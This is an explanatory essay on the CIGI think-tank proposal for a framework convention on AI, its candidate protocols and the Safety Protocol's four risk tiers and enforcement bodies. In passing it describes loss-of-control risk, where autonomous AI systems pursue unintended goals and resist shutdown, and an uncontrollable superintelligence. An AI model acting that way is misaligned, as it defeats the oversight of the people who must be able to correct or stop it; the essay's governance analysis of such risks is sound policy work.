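# Think-tank proposals for a framework convention on global AI challenges

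## What is a framework convention, and why propose one for AI?

A framework convention is an international treaty that sets objectives, general duties and standing bodies for a field, and leaves the detailed rules to further treaties called protocols. States have used this method mainly for environmental problems, most famously in the United Nations climate treaty of 1992. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes using it for artificial intelligence. The paper calls for a founding treaty (the "CIGI convention") and, as an early priority under it, a protocol on global risks to public safety and security (the "Safety Protocol"). It focuses on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general systems, including possible future ones that exceed human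 ability. Other expert groups have proposed their own founding treaties.

A framework convention contains up-front commitments, which bind a state as soon as the convention is in force for it. Everything else is a deferred matter, which the parties must settle later in a protocol, an annex or a joint decision. How much a proposal would change depends largely on which matters it defers.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

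A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Negotiators settle the text, by consensus or by a vote, and governments then sign it. For most treaties with many members, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, treats signature as a sign that the state intends to consent later. A signatory must meanwhile do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end that duty by making clear that it will not join, and the handbook cites as examples the notifications by the United States and Israel about the statute of the International Criminal Court.

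A state normally consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. Its government deposits a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. The gap between signature and ratification gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can consent in one step, by accession.

Even after ratifying a treaty, a state is not bound by its main rules until the treaty enters into force. This usually happens once a set number of states have ratified. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003), a World Health Organization treaty, required forty ratifications and a further wait of ninety days. A 1956 convention on slavery required two. Some treaties also set conditions on which states must ratify. The Kyoto Protocol to the climate treaty required 55 ratifications, including by industrialised states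 that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, so any one of them can stop it from binding anyone. A state that has consented to a treaty becomes a party once the treaty is in force for that state.

The clause that sets which ratifications a treaty needs to take effect has large consequences. If an AI treaty needed only a few, it could start quickly, but perhaps without the handful of states where companies build the most capable systems. If it required those states to ratify, any one of them could block it.

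### The founding convention

International law has no special category for framework conventions. In *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, Matz-Lück (2009) found no legal definition or fixed model, only some common features. She also pointed out that the ordinary law of treaties governs both the framework and its protocols, so the form is not in itself easier to negotiate or more flexible than any other. Nor does a treaty's title reliably show whether it is a framework convention. CIGI's proposal counts the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime as an example, although its title does not include the word "framework".

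In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas give a working definition of a framework convention as a treaty that is generally open to many states and creates duties that each party owes regardless of what the others do. The duties and the means of carrying them out are underspecified at first, and protocols specify them later. Even a vague duty is legally binding once the treaty is in force, but it is difficult to show that a state has broken it.

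A framework convention normally has at least three kinds of clause. One kind sets the objective for the convention and any later protocols. For example, Article 2 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) commits the whole regime to stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. It gives no figure for that level and no year for reaching it.

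Broad commitments come next, such as the parties' promise in Article 2 of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) to take "appropriate measures" to protect human health and the environment from activities that alter the ozone layer. A party that did nothing would be in breach. But the convention did not limit the production or use of any chemical, and a government could defend almost any serious programme as appropriate.

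The remaining clauses create standing bodies to organise the second step. The main one is the conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the states that have joined, and a secretariat handles the administration. The tobacco convention's conference meets every two years. Bettcher writes in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that it reviews how the parties are implementing the treaty and may adopt protocols, guidelines, annexes and amendments. Guidelines let it add some detail without a new treaty for governments to ratify. The UNFCCC also has a body for scientific and technological advice and another for implementation.

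### Protocols, and who may join them

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists six uses of the word "protocol" in treaty practice. The one that matters here is the protocol that follows a framework convention and turns its broad aims into "specific substantive obligations". The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which states adopted on the basis of the ozone convention. It placed controls on named substances, where the convention had called for appropriate measures.

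A protocol is a separate treaty. When a conference of the parties adopts one, it only settles the text. Each state then decides whether to ratify, and the protocol has its own conditions for entry into force. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications to enter into force, from states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances.

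Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, admitted only parties to the climate convention. This is a common drafting practice, not a legal rule, and the United Nations handbook notes that a number of more recent protocols depart from it. A party to the convention normally has no duty to join any protocol. It can attend the conference of the parties, take part in negotiating a protocol, and then decline to join. The CIGI proposal adopts this model by letting states negotiate and sign protocols individually. A government could therefore be a full party to the CIGI convention without having any obligations under the Safety Protocol.

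Drafters can narrow that gap. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets each state choose among its annexed protocols, but a state must accept at least two to join.

### The piecemeal and hybrid alternatives

In the older, piecemeal approach to making treaties, states negotiate detailed rules for one problem without placing them under a founding convention. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to follow this pattern and to have stronger mechanisms as a result. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 includes the duty to accept safeguards in Article 3 instead of leaving it to a later protocol. Safeguards are checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons.

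Most proposals for AI treaties have also been piecemeal, such as bans on autonomous weapons and moratoria on particular kinds of system. These treaties would bind states to specific commitments, but their scope would be narrower and their text hard to change, because states have rarely found it easy to amend a treaty with many parties. Villalobos and Maas worry that a single detailed AI treaty, negotiated in a hurry, could fix the wrong rules in place for decades.

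A hybrid convention combines the two methods by regulating in detail the issues on which states already agree and deferring the rest. The Basel Convention of 1989, on shipments of hazardous waste between countries, itself contains detailed procedures for shipments. Liability for damage caused by shipments was too contentious, so the drafters deferred it in Article 12, and a separate protocol followed in 1999. Villalobos and Maas favour this design for AI.

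In practice, the types overlap. The WHO tobacco treaty has "framework" in its title, but whole parts of it set out measures to reduce the demand for tobacco and its supply. It therefore helps to check which duties in a proposal would bind from the first day, whatever the proposal is called.

### The case for using the method on AI

The institutes largely agree on the problem. The effects of AI cross borders, so a government that regulates its own companies strictly may not protect its citizens from a pathogen or cyberweapon developed with an AI system built elsewhere. The responses so far are scattered. In 2023 and 2024 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and the African Union worked on a strategy for its continent. Two ethics organisations,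 Globethics and RAIN-Africa, made the same complaint in *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026), calling the existing rules fragmented, Western-led and inconsistently enforced. States also agree on aims far more readily than on rules. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but CIGI found no adequate common safety standards, and no capacity to monitor or enforce them everywhere.

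Only the last point supports a framework convention in particular, and it deserves some caution. A non-binding resolution commits a government to very little, so unanimous agreement on three adjectives is weak evidence that the same governments would accept a binding duty based on them.

Villalobos and Maas argue for the two-step method partly because they think that, without it, the existing rivalry could produce two competing treaties. The United States and its allies might conclude one on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. A coalition of countries in the Global South, perhaps led by China, might conclude another, with strong duties to share the benefits of AI and strict measures against its risks. A framework convention could cover both agendas if its duties on each were vague enough for everyone to accept. They also draw on the legal scholar Timothy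 Meyer, who has argued that standing bodies make it harder for states to choose new negotiating partners for each issue. This helps weaker states, which keep their place in the negotiations when the detailed bargaining begins.

Uncertainty about what AI will do is another reason to propose a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is young, governments could still steer it but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to steer. A convention that defers its detailed rules gives governments time to learn. This helps with only half of the dilemma, though, because while governments learn, companies deploy the technology and economies come to depend on it.

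A more basic objection, which Villalobos and Maas take from Matz-Lück, is that states tend to resort to a framework convention when they are already in political stalemate. The dispute that kept detailed rules out of the convention will remain when states negotiate the protocol. On this view, the method postpones the hard part, and its defenders must show that something in the meantime, such as better science or regular meetings, makes agreement more likely.

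### Outlines, full texts and recommendations

People who follow this debate speak loosely of "draft" AI conventions. The documents in question differ a good deal in how much they settle.

CIGI's paper outlines what a convention might contain but includes no treaty articles. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest an objective, a set of principles, a conference of the parties and other components, such as ways to review implementation and resolve disputes. They call these suggestions preliminary and list developing a "model" convention among the next steps. Much of the paper describes what a treaty "could" or "should" include. Any statement that the CIGI convention would require something is therefore about its authors' intentions, since there is no treaty wording to interpret. Small differences in wording, such as whether parties "shall" act or "shall endeavour" to act, often determine how much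 a treaty requires of them.

The *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024) is written out article by article, so readers can test each clause, which they cannot do with an outline. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich published it after a summit there in July 2024, with contributions from more than fifty experts. It covers definitions, prohibited uses of AI and the areas of life that matter most for human rights. It has no more legal standing than an outline, since scholars wrote it and no conference of states has adopted it. The institute presents it as a way to start a debate. IEAI hoped to bring the text to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025, and in 2026 Globethics and RAIN-Africa were still urging the Council to lead the opening of discussions on a binding convention.

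The shortest of the documents is a one-paragraph recommendation from an expert panel of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel called for a UN framework convention on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks. It named the instrument and its broad purpose but did not draft the duties or work out which of them belong in the founding treaty and which in a protocol.

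## What would states commit to by joining the CIGI convention?

A government that joined the CIGI convention without any of its protocols would accept almost no duties that affect how its companies or agencies build and use AI. It would endorse an objective and a set of principles, and take part in the meetings where states negotiate everything else. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the contents of the founding treaty in roughly five hundred words and give the Safety Protocol several times as much space.

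### Where the proposal came from

Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara wrote the paper at CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, a programme that studies how governments could jointly manage severe risks from advanced AI. They published it in 2024 and hoped that the UN consultations on AI then under way and the AI Safety Summits, which began in Britain in 2023, would adopt its measures. They call their recommendations preliminary and invite corrections. Their views are not necessarily CIGI's.

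Cass-Beggs and Clare had also commented on the earlier paper by Villalobos and Maas, but their outline puts every specific obligation in a protocol rather than following the hybrid design the latter two scholars favour.

The authors want states to adopt the convention and at least one protocol as soon as possible and improve them later. They argue for speed partly because AI systems posing global-scale risks could arrive within a few years, a possibility they call small. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists the paper among proposals to coordinate AI safety through concrete measures, a description that fits the Safety Protocol better than the convention.

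### The objective and its three parts

The convention would begin with a broad objective, for which the authors suggest "beneficial, safe and inclusive artificial intelligence on behalf of all humanity". This is vaguer than the UN climate convention's objective, which at least refers to something scientists can measure, the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. There is no comparable measure of whether AI is beneficial, safe and inclusive.

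Three sub-objectives would sit under this aim, each answering a problem that the authors think no government can solve alone.

The first sub-objective is to realise and share the benefits of AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect markets to fall short of this. People in poorer countries may not be able to use AI at all. In Africa, 37 per cent of people use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. Companies and individual governments also have too little incentive to produce global public goods, such as vaccines and green technologies, even where AI makes them cheaper to develop. And much of the wealth from AI could go to the few people or organisations that control the most productive systems.

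The CIGI paper also argues that states and companies will accept redistribution more readily, and are more likely to honour it, if they promise it before the gains arrive. It cites the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal under which AI companies would promise to donate all profits above a very high level, such as one per cent of world economic output. By this reasoning, a duty to share the gains belongs in the founding treaty, where states would accept it earliest, but the outline leaves it to a protocol, and not the one that would be negotiated first.

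The second sub-objective is to mitigate global risks, because dangerous AI crosses borders. The paper concentrates on two such risks. One is weaponisation, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. AI could help groups build such weapons when they could not have done so before. The other is loss of control, in which autonomous systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and resist attempts to shut them down. The authors think states may need joint means to monitor AI development, identify systems too dangerous to build and stop anyone from building them.

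The last sub-objective concerns who makes major decisions about AI. A small group of people in high-income countries currently chooses which advanced systems to develop and release, although the risks fall on everyone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that this group lacks the legitimacy to decide for the world on questions such as whether to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities, when to let AI oversee critical systems, and what rights an AI system should have if it ever gained moral standing. They want inclusive deliberation to start now, because AI might develop too quickly for governments to set up a good process later.

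### Six suggested principles

The paper names seven values that the principles should reflect: cooperation, inclusivity, equity, proportionality, effectiveness, preparedness and adaptability. It then suggests six more specific principles. In these, the parties could:

- recognise that the opportunities and challenges of advanced AI make international cooperation necessary;
- affirm that decision making must be inclusive, so that benefits and risks fall fairly across humanity;
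- assert that the extent of cooperation should be proportionate to the scale of the challenges;
- assert that joint action must be "sufficient to be fully effective" in achieving the convention's objectives, while keeping any intrusion on sovereignty and other aims to a minimum;
- commit to tackling the many different challenges that AI raises, starting with the most urgent, such as critical risks to public safety; and
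- recognise that joint action should be ready for worst-case scenarios and easy to adapt to others.

Parties would "recognise", "affirm" and "assert" five of the six principles, which a government can do by signing. Only the fifth principle contains a commitment to act, with no specified action or deadline.

Some of the principles also support conflicting positions. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely could cite the proportionality principle to argue for light cooperation, while another could cite the principle on worst cases to demand extensive cooperation. Both could join the convention without changing their minds. That would make it easier to agree on the text but harder to agree on the first protocol.

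### The conference and the procedural clauses

The only body the outline would certainly create is a conference of the parties, which would convene and guide negotiations on protocols. The authors accept that states may need other institutions to implement, monitor and enforce particular rules, but suggest leaving those to the protocols so that disputes over these institutions' powers do not delay the founding treaty.

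This advice has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The climate convention set up its own body for scientific and technological advice, but CIGI's scientific commission, which would assess the risks of different kinds of AI system, appears only in the Safety Protocol. The states negotiating that protocol would therefore need another source of scientific advice, perhaps the international scientific report on advanced AI that governments agreed to support at the 2023 summit. The paper also suggests that the Safety Protocol's institutions could later serve other protocols. A state that had stayed out of the Safety Protocol might then have its benefit-sharing rules run by bodies it had no part in designing.

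The paper describes the conference as one of "signatory states". Read literally, this would include governments that had signed the convention but never ratified it. Treaties normally reserve full membership for parties and let other states attend as observers, so a drafter would probably correct the wording.

The authors cover the remaining components in one short paragraph, which says that framework conventions typically include ways to review implementation, promote compliance and resolve disputes, as well as other implementing clauses. They do not say which versions they prefer. A dispute clause can require a binding court judgment or only talks between the governments, so the choice could matter more than any of the principles.

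### Nine candidate protocols

The paper suggests subjects for nine protocols, lettered A to I, and groups them roughly by sub-objective.

| Sub-objective | Protocol | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | A | Wide and fair access to safe AI tools, capacity and skills |
| | B | Use of AI to produce global public goods |
| | C | Fair sharing of benefits, such as the gains from higher productivity |
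| Mitigate global risks | D | Public safety, including weaponisation and loss of control (the Safety Protocol) |
| | E | Concentration of power in the control of AI |
| | F | AI "super-persuasion" and freedom of thought |
| | G | Military use of AI |
| Make legitimate decisions | H | Legitimate and effective decisions on AI developments that affect all humanity |
| | I | Worldwide reflection on artificial general intelligence and sentient AI |

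Cass-Beggs and colleagues call these topics "illustrative only". They accept that existing agreements may already cover some of them in part, and that others may fit better in separate treaties. Joining the convention would therefore not commit a state to negotiating nine protocols, or these nine in particular. They work out only the Safety Protocol in any detail. They put it first because the possible harm is so large and could come soon, and because they expect rival governments to agree more easily on avoiding a catastrophe than on other AI problems.

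It is odd to postpone Protocol H, because legitimate decision making is one of the convention's three purposes and the conference of the parties would take important decisions from its first meeting, including which protocols to negotiate. Until the protocol was agreed, the conference would have to choose its priorities without rules for legitimate decisions, and the outline gives it no voting rule to use in the meantime. With consensus, one government could keep a subject off the agenda, while with majority voting, a large group of states without advanced AI companies could outvote the few that have them.

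### A ledger of commitments

The paper contains no treaty articles, so sorting its elements into duties, principles and deferred matters requires judging how a drafter would most plausibly write each one. The table is based on a generous reading of the outline and lists an element as a binding duty wherever a drafter could easily write it as one.

| Head | Element | What it would mean for a party |
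|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Commitment to address the range of AI challenges, urgent ones first | Make some effort in good faith, with no stated action or date |
| Binding duty | Conference of the parties | Accept it as the place where states negotiate protocols and take joint decisions |
| Binding duty | Review of implementation | Supply whatever information the final clause requires |
| Binding duty | Compliance and dispute clauses | Follow procedures that negotiators have yet to choose |
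| Guiding principle | Objective and three sub-objectives | Interpret the convention and its protocols in their light |
| Guiding principle | The five principles that parties would recognise, affirm or assert | Take them into account in negotiations and joint decisions |
| Deferred matter | Subjects of protocols A to I | Nothing, until the party joins a protocol on the subject |
| Deferred matter | Institutions beyond the conference | Nothing, until a protocol creates them |
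| Deferred matter | Standards for AI systems, and their monitoring and enforcement | Nothing, until the party joins a protocol that contains them |

Three of the four binding duties concern procedure. The outline lacks the general duty to act that other framework conventions place on each party. The ozone convention's call for "appropriate measures", for instance, was loose but applied to each government separately. CIGI seems to have folded general duties into its principles, which it describes as a foundation of "values, priorities and commitments", but these mostly describe what joint action should look like. If negotiators adopted the outline as it stands, it would require less of an individual government than the ozone convention did before the Montreal Protocol.

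The outline also omits some matters that no protocol could settle. It does not define the AI systems that the convention covers, although its subjects range from access to everyday tools to the control of superintelligence. It does not set the parties' financial contributions or establish a secretariat, though the conference could do both at its opening meeting. It also does not specify how many ratifications are needed for entry into force, which has to be in the convention itself. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that does not specify how it enters into force normally does so only when every state that negotiated it has consented, so a single state could hold up a treaty that is meant to come quickly.

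### The first year after entry into force

Suppose the convention entered into force on the same day for the United States, whose companies build some of the most capable AI systems, and Malawi, whose companies do not. Neither country has joined a protocol, because none exists yet.

Both governments would send delegates to the first conference of the parties. There they would adopt rules of procedure, agree on a budget and decide which protocol to negotiate first, probably the one on safety. If the final text included a duty to report on implementation, each government could fill its report with existing policies, since the convention would not require any new ones.

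Joining would not require the United States to stop anything. An American company could begin the largest training run in history the day after the country joined without telling the conference, and the government would have no duty to license the company or inspect its data centres. The armed forces could go on buying autonomous systems. The United States could conceivably breach the convention by refusing to take part in its work at all, because a party must carry out a treaty in good faith. But it would be hard to accuse a government of a breach if it attended the meetings and argued against every draft.

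Parties to a framework convention usually share the cost of its meetings and staff on a scale they agree among themselves. The United States would presumably pay far more than Malawi, and both sums would be small relative to national budgets. The convention would give Malawi no money for computing power, internet connections or training, since those would depend on protocols A and C. In the first year, a poor country would therefore gain only a seat in the negotiations, despite the paper's argument that states should promise to share the gains early.

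Under the CIGI proposal, the convention is meant to be supplemented soon by protocols. The proposal calls for "rapid universal agreement" on objectives and equally rapid action by a smaller group of key states on the most urgent dangers. If the Safety Protocol entered into force in the same year as the convention and the United States joined it, American companies could face licensing and even prohibitions. However, the outline doesn't set a date for the first protocol or oblige any party to join it.

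### Could anyone enforce the principles?

The outline's strongest wording requires joint action to be "sufficient to be fully effective". If the conference spent three years on a licensing system for advanced AI and the United States blocked it, Malawi could allege a breach of this principle.

The principle sets a standard for joint action but gives no state a share of the work, so the parties would immediately run into trouble over who had broken it. A lawyer for the United States could argue that the parties had failed collectively and that no single government was responsible.

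Malawi would then have to show what "fully effective" action would have been. The test refers to the convention's objectives, so a tribunal would have to decide how much licensing is needed to make AI beneficial, safe and inclusive for all humanity. Experts disagree about the size of the risks, and the paper says that methods for assessing them are in their infancy. Even if Malawi proved its point, the second half of the principle would offer a defence, because it requires joint action to intrude as little as possible on sovereignty. The principle gives no rule for cases where only intrusive measures would be effective, which are the cases where governments are most likely to disagree.

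It is also unclear where Malawi would take its complaint. The outline calls for a way to resolve disputes but doesn't describe one. The paper proposes an adjudicator who could hear disputes between states, but as part of the Safety Protocol, which the United States has blocked in this example.

No state could enforce the principle as written against another, but it could still have some influence. Under treaty law, courts must read a treaty's terms in light of its object and purpose, so the principle might help clarify an unclear clause in a later protocol. Delegates could also quote it against a weak draft, which might embarrass a government that had accepted it.

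The other principles are similarly hard to enforce. The one on inclusive decisions has slightly more force because some violations would be easy to see, for example if the conference handed all its important choices to a closed group of rich countries. A party that did nothing at all would violate the commitment to address the wide range of challenges. To make the principle on worst cases enforceable, drafters would have to turn it into a task for each government, such as submitting an emergency plan by a fixed date.

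### What the initiative has published since 2024

The paper's next steps include working with states and other groups to develop a model convention and model protocols, and stress testing the measures against difficult scenarios. It also calls for more research and for governments to begin drafting. The initiative has followed up on some of this, but it does not appear to have published a model convention.

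The proposal's most direct follow-up, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), concerns an institution in the Safety Protocol. It sets out why countries might build the most advanced AI together in one laboratory, and compares this with a national "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. It uses laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens as a precedent for the joint lab's operating rules and decision making, and considers how to keep sensitive information from leaking. The paper adds detail to a matter that had been left for later, and does not change the duties in the founding treaty.

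*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that CIGI held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible situations in 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody could control. They examined what governments might need from one another, but did not test the text of the 2024 outline. The report cites that outline as an example of the binding agreement that states would probably need to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence.

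The 2024 paper would have banned a system that assessors found too dangerous. The 2026 report recommends preventing anyone from developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. The report also raises the possibility of international limits on how far societies automate their decisions, so that people do not gradually lose their influence over economies and governments. None of the nine candidate protocols covers that subject directly, which is one point in favour of having left the list open.

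Cass-Beggs and da Mota also address concentrations of power, the subject of protocol E. They doubt that ordinary constitutional checks would hold against a faction that controlled both a superintelligence and an army. They suggest placing such a system under an organisation that includes rival military powers, so that each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. This account of "inclusive decision making" is much more realistic than anything in the 2024 outline, but would be correspondingly harder to negotiate.

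The largest change is in who should act first. The 2024 paper expressed hope for rapid universal agreement on the convention and suggested that a core group could start the Safety Protocol. The 2026 report recommends that other governments lay the foundations of agreements if the leading AI powers will not cooperate, so that those powers could join later. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Cass-Beggs called for countries to define safety limits before anyone creates an uncontrollable superintelligence, according to New Kerala's *India's Crucial Role in Uniting World on AI Governance, Says Global Expert* (2026). He then made his argument in Toronto, where the event notice, Trajectory Labs' *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, advertised the case for a coalition of "willing middle powers and others", with Canada helping to lead it.

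Such a coalition could adopt the CIGI convention without waiting for the United States or China, provided that the convention could enter into force without their ratification. The light founding duties would suit this plan, since both countries could join later without committing to much. Until they joined and also accepted the Safety Protocol, the treaty would not bind the two governments with authority over most of the companies that the proposal identifies as a concern.

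## What does CIGI's proposed safety protocol require, and what does it leave blank?

The Safety Protocol contains nearly all the obligations in CIGI's plan that would change how companies and governments behave. A state that joined would accept three duties, apply stricter rules to riskier AI systems, and deal with five international bodies. But the outline gives no figures for the risk levels and no voting rule for the council that would set them.

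Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the duties "possible obligations" and accept that governments and researchers must still work out which to adopt and how to enforce them.

### Why safety would come first

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give three reasons for negotiating this protocol early. First, they think that AI weapons, or an AI system beyond human control, could cause trillions of dollars in damage and kill millions or even billions of people. Second, the danger could come soon. Third, every society wants to avoid such a catastrophe, so agreement on safety may be "somewhat easier to achieve" than agreement on other AI problems.

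The political reason is the weakest. Two governments can want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about how likely it is, or about which of them should slow down. Each would also gain by breaking the rules while its rival kept them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge this temptation elsewhere, when they explain why AI agreements would have to be verifiable and enforceable.

CIGI's paper adds that putting safety first need not delay the other protocols, because governments can negotiate several at once. The United States can do this more easily than a country with a small foreign ministry.

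### Three duties for states

The first duty that Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest would require each state to prevent anyone from building or using an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to the public worldwide. Because the duty covers development, a government would be in breach if a company on its territory trained such a system, even if the company never released it. The wording does not exempt armed forces, although another of the nine candidate protocols covers military AI.

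This duty would apply within each state's "sphere of effective control", which could be hard to determine. An American company might train a system in a data centre in the Gulf, with engineers working from London. All three governments could probably stop the project, but the outline does not specify which of them would have to.

The outline also makes an exception for systems that "the international community" has authorised. No such body exists, so a drafter would have to name one, presumably the protocol's council. The exception fits badly with the rest of the outline, which prohibits unacceptably dangerous systems everywhere until better safeguards reduce the risk.

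Under the second duty, states would follow common standards and enforce them at home. The standards could include limits on risk, rules for AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power, liability for damage, and accreditation of outside safety testers. Almost none of these standards would exist when a state joined. International bodies would write them later and revise them as the technology changed, so a government would be promising to enforce rules it had not yet seen, and those rules could grow to cover most of its country's AI industry.

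The third duty is to "fully cooperate" with verification, including suitable monitoring of AI facilities. Verification means checking that states and companies follow the rules.

### Four tiers of risk

The rules for any particular AI system would depend on its assessed risk to global public safety.

| Tier | Assessed risk | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | None, though a shared liability scheme might apply. Governments may regulate as they wish |
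| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety methods bring the risk down to a tolerable level |

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would require everyone involved in developing or using a system in this tier to have a licence. Read literally, that includes every customer of a popular chatbot, but negotiators would probably limit the rule to developers, computing suppliers and perhaps large business users. To get a licence, a company might have to let outsiders evaluate its system and show that it could protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from determined hackers.

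The joint laboratory is meant to remove the pressure to cut corners that companies and countries face when they compete. This only works if all the serious competitors accept the restriction, because the laboratory would itself be competing with any that stayed outside.

One of the protocol's principles is that restrictions should be proportionate to risk, which the paper defines as likelihood multiplied by severity. This formula can give the same result for very different dangers. A system with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, and so does a system with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million. Only the pandemic would be a global catastrophe, and the outline does not specify whether the accident would count as a risk under the protocol.

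The tiers draw on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They compare three ways for a regulator to decide when an AI system needs more safeguards: by the computing power used to train it, by what it can do, or directly by the likelihood and severity of the harm it might cause. They consider a limit on risk itself the most principled choice, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a case. They therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability limits, and to use risk estimates to help set them. CIGI's four tiers define acceptable risk in words alone, which the three researchers found that regulators in other industries very rarely do.

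CIGI's outline thus gives risk estimates a larger role than its own source recommends. The difference might be smaller in practice, because the experts who assess systems for the protocol could use capability tests and computing power as evidence, and could publish a list of abilities that would place a system in the joint-laboratory tier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* shows that most other treaty proposals start with a fixed amount of computing power, which is a cruder measure but much easier to check.

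### Who assesses, who decides and who enforces

A scientific commission would assess how dangerous different types of AI system are and keep its assessments up to date. It would advise the council, a political body that would set the boundaries between tiers. The council would also handle amendments to the protocol, priorities for the joint laboratory and action against states that break the rules.

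Cass-Beggs and da Mota restate this division of labour in their 2026 report: scientists estimate a system's benefits and risks, and a political process, ideally one that includes citizens, decides how much risk to accept. In principle, this keeps politicians from voting on technical findings.

An agency would do most of the daily work. It would write the licensing standards and accredit national organisations to issue licences and carry out audits. In countries with no suitable organisation, the agency would issue licences and carry out audits itself. It would also monitor states and individual companies.

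The joint laboratory would do safety research and run the only facility allowed to train systems too risky for a licence. The council would have to authorise each of these systems, on the agency's recommendation, and the expected global benefits would have to justify the risk. The fifth body, the adjudicator, would hear disputes between states and some cases from countries without adequate laws of their own, for example on liability.

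The protocol splits responsibility for enforcement among several bodies. If the agency discovered that a company was training a dangerous system without a licence, it could recommend how member states should respond. The adjudicator could find that the company's government had broken the protocol and recommend a penalty to the council, which could then decide on sanctions. National governments would presumably have to impose them. None of the five bodies could shut down a data centre by itself. The outline doesn't say whether governments would have to follow the agency's recommendation, or whether they could act on it before the adjudicator had ruled, by which time a training run might have finished.

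### How much risk is too much?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to industries that already manage serious dangers, such as aviation and medicine, as guides for setting the limits. The only figure they cite, from a 1999 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, is that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core must typically be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

That figure is less strict than it sounds. It applies to each reactor, and the world has roughly 400. If each only just met the limit, severe core damage would occur somewhere about once every 25 years. Core damage also doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because the building around the reactor may contain most of the radiation, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. A limit on AI catastrophes that could kill millions would have to be far lower.

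Other limits would give negotiators very different starting points. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures that prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. They also cite British rules on the risk that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, with a zone between the two. These bands are closer to CIGI's tiers than a single cut-off would be. But engineers can base such figures on long records of how pumps, valves and aircraft parts fail, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

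The paper proposes a rule for dealing with this lack of data. When scientists disagree about a type of system, they should produce a reasonable range of risk estimates, and the most conservative ones, meaning those that put the risk highest, should inform the decision. The rule is meant to push developers to improve the science, since better evidence could narrow the range and move a system into a less restrictive tier.

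### An invented example

To use invented numbers, the council might define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least ten million people. It might then put systems with less than a 1 in 10,000,000 chance per year of causing one in the unregulated tier. The licensing tier would run from there up to 1 in 100,000, and the joint-laboratory tier from there up to 1 in 10,000. Anything riskier would be prohibited.

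Five teams of experts then assess a new system:

| Team | Estimated chance of a catastrophe per year | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2,000,000 | Two: licence |
| B | 1 in 800,000 | Two: licence |
| C | 1 in 300,000 | Two: licence |
| D | 1 in 50,000 | Three: joint laboratory |
| E | 1 in 2,000 | Four: prohibition |

Three of the five teams would license the system, and so would a council that used the middle estimate. A council that used the average, about 1 in 9,500, would prohibit it, because Team E's figure outweighs all the others.

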